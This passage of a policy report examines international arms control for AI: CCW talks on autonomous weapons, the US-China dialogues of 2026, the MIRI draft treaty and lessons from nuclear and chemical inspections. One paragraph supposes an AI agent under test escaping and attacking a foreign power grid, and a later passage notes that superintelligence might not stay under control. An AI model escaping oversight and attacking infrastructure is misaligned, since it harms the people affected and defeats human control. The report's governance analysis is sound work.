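Beyond urging states to act, the Assembly can create a treaty over the objections of major powers, but it can't make them join. It can convene negotiations in which a majority decides, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted that treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked. Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States signed that treaty but never ratified it, and Russia did not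 sign.

CCW parties can also start negotiations without unanimity. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, and in September Panama suggested exploring this option. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate are just over half of the 128, though some might not want to force a conference on the others. By established practice, the conference would still need consensus to adopt a protocol.

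### The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers

Supporters of the CCW can cite one success against a weapon that armies had hardly begun to use. In October 1995, a review conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on laser weapons that cause permanent blindness. The United States had been developing such lasers, and China had offered a portable one for sale that year. Shortly before the conference ended, the Pentagon adopted a policy against weapons designed to blind, and it cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system at about the same time. The United States, Russia and China later joined the protocol, and armies have not used blinding lasers on any significant scale.

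The protocol shows that military powers can agree by consensus to give up a weapon early. It also seems to have slowed a small arms race, but the Pentagon changed its policy first, so public pressure and doubts about the weapon's usefulness may have done more to slow it.

Agreement on blinding lasers was easier than it is likely to be for autonomous weapons. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Armies also had other ways to disable enemy soldiers, and the idea of deliberately blinding people revolted the public. Autonomy is much more useful to armies than blinding lasers. A drone that can finish an attack on its own still works when the enemy jams its radio link, which is one reason for the interest in such drones in Ukraine.

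The laser protocol defines the weapons it covers by what their designers intended, while the September text on autonomous weapons defines them by what they can do. Armed forces would probably accept a definition based on intent more readily, because they could keep versatile systems by declaring another main purpose, but for the same reason it would restrict them less.

Even this precedent does not directly limit development. The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not research or production, and it has no inspectors. A state could lawfully keep a stock of the lasers in case a rival broke the rule. A protocol on autonomous weapons that followed this model would not restrict research or production either.

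### The Mine Ban Treaty and its withdrawals

Campaigners often recommend moving negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines.

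More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never did. The treaty still seems to have influenced some of them. Open trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped, China destroyed much of its stockpile, and in 2014 the United States pledged not to use the mines outside the Korean peninsula. The treaty did not cause all of this, since the United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992.

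The mine ban treaty had the least influence on non-members when they thought they needed mines. Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. The first Trump administration reversed the American pledge to limit their use in 2020. President Biden restored the pledge in 2022, but sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

The war then led some members to leave the mine ban treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the fighting ends. Five departures are few among more than 160 members, and most of the others face no comparable threat. But the five left when they saw a military need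 for mines, so their departures are better evidence of how well the ban holds under pressure than the continued membership of a hundred states with no use for mines.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could probably be ready within a year or two. It could stop companies in member countries from making them and might make other governments reluctant to admit buying them. But the leading states in the technology would almost certainly stay outside at first. That would weaken other states' confidence that their rivals will hold back, which restraint depends on in the assurance game. Finland joined the mine ban although Russia had not, and left when it judged the danger too great. A neighbour of a country with swarms of autonomous drones would face the same choice.

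### Whether success in Geneva would slow any race

A binding protocol would affect the military competition more than the other two. An army gains less from a weapon it is not allowed to use, so a ban on systems that target people would make it less valuable to get such systems first. Testing rules could also reduce the advantage of haste, because a state could not lawfully field a weapon until it understood its likely effects. These benefits depend on governments believing that their rivals comply. The CCW has no inspectors, and an outsider can't easily tell from a wrecked drone whether a person approved the strike.

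Any rules that came out of the Geneva talks would leave the race for frontier AI much as it is. Delegates are discussing how armed forces may lawfully use one kind of weapon, and some have tried to limit the talks to that subject. India wants any rules to leave legitimate research and development alone. Turkey put on record that the September report does not affect research or industry and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. The elements the chair described would not limit how much training compute a company uses or when it releases a model.

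The talks could still help indirectly by building trust. In September, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, calling this a confidence-building measure. India also wanted the expert group to discuss how countries put the agreed elements into practice. If American and Chinese officers learned how the other side reviews and tests its weapons, each government might become more confident that its rival was not rushing them into service. But a government can describe careful procedures without following them, so these exchanges would be much less persuasive than a visible sacrifice, such as cancelling a weapon.

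Limiting this one use of AI may matter more. If two drone forces react to each other faster than their commanders can, they could start a fight that neither government wanted. Besides causing casualties, such a clash would increase hostility between the two countries, one source of the enmity that makes states cut safety in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A rule that kept people in control of attacks could prevent some of these incidents, even if it did nothing to slow the training of new models. But it would have to bind the countries most likely to clash, and two of them, the United States and Russia, currently oppose making it law.

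## Agreements that states have made or proposed specifically for AI

The Geneva talks concern one military use of AI, and any single party can block them. Governments that write an agreement specifically for AI can choose its subject, members and voting rule. So far they have mostly signed texts that require very little of them. The agreements with hard limits are drafts by researchers, and no government has adopted one.

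### Declarations on military AI and nuclear weapons

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential military uses of AI, test systems rigorously, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia have not. The declaration has no legal force, and nobody checks whether endorsers test their weapons properly. The November revision removed a passage calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

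The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits in 2023, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first summit in The Hague. About 60 endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved fast.

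If he is right, declarations like these can't do much. They include no way to detect violations and no penalties for them, so a government that plans to race can sign as easily as one that doesn't.

The two most important states, the United States and China, made the narrowest of these promises. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained similar language on nuclear weapons. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

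The Lima statement probably required little change from either side, because there is no public evidence that either had planned to let software launch nuclear weapons. It could still be useful because it slightly reduces each side's fear that the other has automated its nuclear forces, a fear that gives each a reason to automate its own. But it does not cover AI that advises the people in charge, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might simply accept what the software recommends.

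### Two United Nations bodies for AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

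The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments. But the panel cannot make companies show it their unreleased models, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

The panel could affect the AI race by changing what governments believe about the danger. If American and Chinese scientists both signed a finding, their governments' views of the risk might move closer together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a similar body founded in 1988, gave governments a shared account of the science before they negotiated the 1992 climate convention, but emissions kept rising afterwards. A yearly report may also be too slow for a technology that changes within months.

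In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, so it would not necessarily restrain anyone's AI development.

### The United States and China in 2026

When Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House then released a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super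 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The two governments used different terms. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), while China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a more serious limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan).

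An incident channel helps mostly after something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escaped and attacked a Chinese power network. Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the warning would also reveal that an American system could carry out such an attack, so the US government might prefer to stay silent. The channel reduces one danger of a race, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to race.

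Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing methods is a sensible place to start because each side would learn whether the other takes testing seriously. Neither would have to publish results that reveal how close the race is, and knowing that can lead rivals to cut back on safety.

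### The Shenzhen understanding and the new chip rule

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions of the agreement. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the second, neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

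The difference matters because the broad version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the narrow one covers only the start of a large operation. Under the narrow version, a general could order an attack by thousands of drones that then chose their own targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). It is not clear that the narrow version would restrict anything the command does.

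No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA. Xi's published remarks don't single out military decisions. In the account from China's official news agency, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account as of 20 November. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. By contrast, both governments included the 2024 Lima statement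 in their written accounts.

Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety, but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation at the summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump's support for moderate regulations is compatible with his rejection of global ones if he accepts rules that two governments write for themselves and opposes rules from an international body. He has not said what a moderate rule would be.

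The understanding mainly relates to the military incentive to automate. Kitsch Liao, a China expert at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove people from the process if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint would remove that reason. But Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations in wartime.

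The understanding does not cover the race for frontier AI. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead, partly because he regards Chinese models as a source of cyberattacks.

The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. The Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November that took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

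Earlier controls mainly covered chip shipments, so Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

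China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that when a state's words and actions don't match, foreign audiences go by the actions. That is a reason to expect Beijing to pay more attention to the rule than to the understanding. Mueller still recommends dialogue, because it could make both rivals a little more content with the existing situation.

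The rule could slow the race or speed it up. With less computing power, Chinese companies may fall too far behind to gain much from cutting safety. But they also have more reason to develop their own chips, which Bessent already gave as the reason China ordered few H200s. Washington could, though, offer to loosen the controls in return for limits on training.

### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed draft treaties on frontier AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other states. The coalition would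 stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until it could continue safely, but people could keep using existing systems. A new technical body would collect declarations and carry out inspections.

The main limit is on training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer declares the run in advance and inspectors monitor it |
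| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations, because developers could otherwise make a released model much more capable without training a new one from scratch.

The ceiling is low by current standards. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at about 3 × 10^23 operations, and that used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. The draft would therefore allow new models to use about three times as much training computation as GPT-3 but only a twentieth as much as GPT-4, which would stop the leading companies from training new models at their current scale.

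To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to register every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and move the chips to sites that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect almost no individuals, but many universities and small companies. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a registered site.

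A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so a prohibited run would take almost five years, by which time the cheater's chips would be badly out of date. The roughly 760 chips that a Chinese company can still use at one foreign data centre under the American rule would finish the same run in less than six weeks. Unilateral export controls can slow a rival, but they leave far more computing power available than a treaty meant to stop frontier training could allow.

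Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months. If this continued for three years, a training run at the ceiling would match one that uses 2.3 × 10^25 operations today, slightly more than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. The draft therefore prohibits research that makes training much more efficient. It also prohibits work that would undermine inspections, such as developing methods for training one large model on many small, scattered groups of chips. National laws, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would support the ban.

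The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to accept and to apply. A better algorithm is harder to detect than a stock of chips, which inspectors can count, because it can fit in a short document. Much of the work that makes AI cheaper for ordinary customers also makes a fixed ceiling less effective, so officials would have to decide case by case which mathematics and computer science is dangerous. Without the ban, however, the coalition would have to keep lowering the ceiling, which would bring more and more ordinary users under inspection.

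If it worked, the agreement would weaken racing incentives more than any declaration could. A lead in frontier AI is worth much less when nobody may use it to build the next system, and inspections would give cheaters less time before others respond. Governments would impose the limits on companies by law, which would also address the commercial race. States outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort.

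Politics is the main obstacle, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for such an agreement does not exist yet. The United States would give up the most, because its companies lead. A government that considers the danger small has little reason to accept that loss. There is some support in Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, said in November 2026 that lawmakers should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. But Trump promised at the summit to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so the United States is unlikely to accept the MIRI draft while he is president.

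Another objection is that delay could itself be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is. On that view, a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Her argument counts strongly against a pause that each side has to take on trust, but less against a treaty with working inspections, which would reduce that uncertainty.

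### An "IAEA for AI" and other lighter designs

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers used the resulting systems. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

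This is less restrictive than the MIRI draft because a company that passed the checks could continue. Companies would still compete to be first, but each would have less to gain from skipping tests if its rivals had to pass the same ones. How much this helped would depend on how strict the tests were and how many projects they covered.

The IAEA checks limits that the NPT and similar treaties set. Governments would have to agree on a limit for AI before inspectors could check it, so the comparison with the IAEA is weaker than it sounds.

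The IAEA also did not stop the leading nuclear powers from racing. It began work in 1957, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they reached about 70,000 warheads, almost all American or Soviet. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear states to accept inspections of their weapons programmes. A similar system for AI might keep other countries away from the frontier while the United States and China continued to race. To slow the race between them, the agency would need access to American and Chinese AI laboratories, and the IAEA never had equivalent access to the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories.

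In the nuclear case, countries accepted inspections that their rivals escaped partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager's proposed pact between a leader and a laggard follows the same logic. Mueller's general advice is to make such rewards continuous and conditional on good behaviour, since a state that has already received everything has less reason to keep its side of the agreement.

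Robert Trager and colleagues proposed another model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether each country regulates AI companies properly and certify those that do. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI developed in uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation already has a similar system, in which an international organisation audits national regulators and countries can refuse flights from those with poor oversight.

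This would expose fewer company secrets, because the international staff would inspect regulators while national officials inspected the laboratories. Access to foreign markets would give governments a reason to regulate even if they did not share the safety concerns. But the threat of losing that access works best against small countries, since few governments could easily refuse American AI if the United States failed its audit. The design also leaves out military AI, where some of the strongest racing incentives are.

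### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously considered putting a decisive new technology, nuclear energy, under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of nuclear production. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough while national programmes continued, because much of the work needed for power stations is also needed for bombs. If the authority alone were allowed to do this work, any national plant doing it would be a violation, and nobody would need to establish the plant's purpose.

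The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss control, and keep the veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

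Historians disagree about whether any offer could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and may have been determined to have a bomb under any arrangement. But the order of steps also gave him a reason to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, then trust Washington to give them up later. It also did not help that the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, or that Congress severely restricted the sharing of nuclear information, even with allies, in August. The chip rule of November 2026 is a milder example of the same behaviour, since Washington again offered to cooperate while it worked to protect its lead.

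The MIRI draft improves on the timing of the Baruch Plan. The United States and China would stop large training runs together, so neither would have to disarm first. China is also less far behind than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because its own companies build strong models and the United States has no monopoly. But a freeze would still leave American companies with the best existing models, and China might ask for computing power, chips or access to those models in return for agreeing.

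Enforcement is harder to solve. Baruch wanted to remove the veto because a permanent member of the Security Council could otherwise block its own punishment. Both the United States and China have a veto today, and neither would easily let an outside body punish it. An AI treaty between them would depend mainly on each side's readiness to respond to the other's cheating, whatever powers the text gave inspectors.

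Smaller nuclear agreements came later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the first limits on missile numbers came in 1972. One case can't prove that comprehensive control always fails, but it suggests that partial agreements are easier to reach and may come only after both sides have armed. Supporters of a halt to frontier AI think an agreement at that stage would be too late, because a superintelligence, unlike a stockpile of missiles, might not stay under anyone's control.

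### Whether AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, give a more general reason to doubt treaties on AI. They argue that AI is in a "dead zone", where inspectors can't verify an agreement without learning secrets that no government would reveal. Their paper is in Kreps and colleagues' collection, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

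Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also spreading through the armed forces and the economy, so that access would reveal a great deal about both. Nuclear inspections were easier for states to accept because a visitor to a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call the idea of an IAEA for AI "fundamentally flawed" for the large general models on which companies build other products.

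Their argument works well against a rule that bans only military uses of AI, but it is weaker against a limit on all large training runs. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who find an unregistered group of chips don't need to know whether it serves an army or a bank, just as inspectors under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would not have needed to know what a national uranium plant was for. Inspections could still expose secrets, because data centres contain valuable models and customer data, though researchers have proposed ways to check chips and computation without reading the models. The MIRI draft's research ban fits the dead zone much better, since nobody can enforce it without knowing what researchers are working on.

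Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make military AI easier to recognise, as policy has previously done for missiles. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed intercontinental missiles and satellite launch rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s armed forces had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while civilian agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which let observers tell the two apart. States could similarly require military AI to run on special chips, on separate networks or with a digital watermark.

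Under their plan, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and require others to follow them before buying military technology or receiving security guarantees. They expect companies to join because members could charge governments more, keep access to valuable markets and get public help with the costs. A small cartel should find it easier to agree than 128 states do. The cartel might also protect its members from new competitors, a danger that Vaynman and Volpe recognise in AI governance more generally.

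A state could hide a military AI system by leaving off the watermark that identifies it, so a missing watermark would not show that a system is civilian. To prevent this, the standards would have to be difficult to avoid, as separate hardware might be, or the penalty for an unmarked weapon would have to be severe. Even a successful cartel would mainly reduce suspicion between armed forces. It would not limit the size of new models, so the race for frontier AI could continue.

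Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that one dominant state could impose rules, because they think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories. They cite DeepSeek's success despite American chip controls. But the most advanced AI chips come from a few factories that depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and DeepSeek has relied heavily on Nvidia chips. Its success shows that controls can be evaded or come too late, but it doesn't show that AI lacks choke points.

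### Adding to an old institution or creating a new one

States could add AI to an existing institution by writing a new protocol or widening its mandate. The institution would already have staff, legal protection for inspectors, and member states used to hosting inspections. The IAEA expanded its work this way after the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol that allows wider access. The agency did not have to amend its founding statute, and more than 140 states have since brought the protocol into force.

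Adding AI to the IAEA's mandate would be a much larger change, because the agency's statute is about atomic energy. An amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members. In 1999 members approved one to enlarge the agency's board, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified it. A dispute over AI could also damage the agency's existing nuclear inspections.

For military uses of AI, an existing institution makes more sense than a new one. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could use familiar rules on targeting and civilian protection, and the main military powers already belong to the convention, although any of them could block the protocol. The UN panel on AI also builds on an existing institution. Governments agreed in September 2024 to establish it, and the General Assembly was able to do so within a year partly because the panel has no power over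 anyone.

The strongest argument for a new body for frontier AI is that its founders can choose the members. A treaty on training compute depends far more on the countries that make and use large numbers of advanced chips than on the other 150 or so. A new organisation could also hire chip engineers and AI researchers, and let a qualified majority adjust technical limits as methods improve. But setting one up can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of negotiations, and the OPCW, which implements it, began work only in 1997.

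A large organisation would also face the American opposition that Kratsios and Trump have expressed. The United States and China could begin with something much smaller, like the joint commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up when they agreed on their first missile limits in 1972. Officials from both countries met in private to settle questions about compliance. The commission needed no approval from other countries and had no authority over either government. The dialogue that began in 2026 could develop into a similar commission, but the United States and China would first have to agree on a limit for it to supervise.

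## What inspections under existing treaties could and could not detect

Many proposals for AI inspections borrow from those that states already accept for nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors have a good record of checking what a state declares but a much poorer one of finding what it hides. The most serious discoveries of hidden programmes came from wars, defectors and intelligence agencies.

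### Nuclear material

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a company's stock. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear facilities and report how much uranium and plutonium each one holds. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories, and put seals and cameras on material in storage. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for", which can mean that someone took material or only that a measurement was slightly wrong.

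The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state needs for one bomb, before the state can finish the weapon. The quantities in the table come from Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
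| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Critics think these quantities are too high, because a bomb may need only an eighth to a half as much. They also think the time goals are out of date, because modern plants enrich uranium faster than older ones.

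For the most sensitive material, the agency wants at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state could get 8 kg by emptying 8 cans or by taking 100 grams from each of 80. Inspectors must check about N(1 − b^(1/r)) cans at random, where N is the number of cans, r is the number the state has tampered with and b is the acceptable chance of missing them all, here 0.1. That comes to 250 cans in the first case and 28 in the second. A quick check can reveal an empty can, but detecting a missing 100 grams takes a precise measurement, so inspectors check many cans roughly and a few very carefully.

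Accounting works less well at large plants. At full capacity, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants need cameras, seals and frequent stocktaking as well as accurate measurements.

Even so, Baker found no case in which a state tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards agreement. The risk of detection probably deterred some governments, but a state that builds secret plants does not need to take material from its declared ones.

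Iraq built secret plants and ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned how close the country had come to a bomb only after its defeat in 1991. The governments that negotiated the standard agreement had designed it to check declared material. They had expected intelligence agencies to report any secret plants, and many of them would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere.

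The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities, including factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect particles for analysis. They found unexplained traces of uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran this way. But a state can say it is unable to open an undeclared location and offer a nearby one instead, and each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

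Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, though he admits that hardly any state has tested it. Inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency can take years to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

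### Chemical weapons

Many industrial chemicals can also kill people, so a list of banned substances would either include chemicals that industry needs or omit some that could be used as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses the general purpose criterion, which treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The criterion permits chlorine for water treatment but not for use in a bomb, and it also covers nerve agents that have not yet been invented.

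Inspectors can't observe intentions, so they rely on lists of chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, and companies that handle more than set amounts must report them through their governments. OPCW inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites a year to check that these reports are accurate and that nobody is making the most dangerous substances there.

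The OPCW has had its greatest success with declared stockpiles. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. The work was slow and expensive, but detection was not difficult because the owners had declared what they held and wanted to get rid of it.

Inspections were less able to detect hidden stocks. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. An assassination takes so little nerve agent that no audit of a 40,000-tonne stockpile would have revealed it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

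For suspicions like these, the convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In almost 30 years no member has ever made such a demand. A government that did so might reveal its intelligence sources, face a retaliatory demand, or be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The last risk is considerable because the host can keep the team out of the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country, which is enough time to remove or destroy a few kilograms of chemicals.

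The rules for these visits are still useful as a model. Under "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is not being used to violate the treaty.

### Biological weapons

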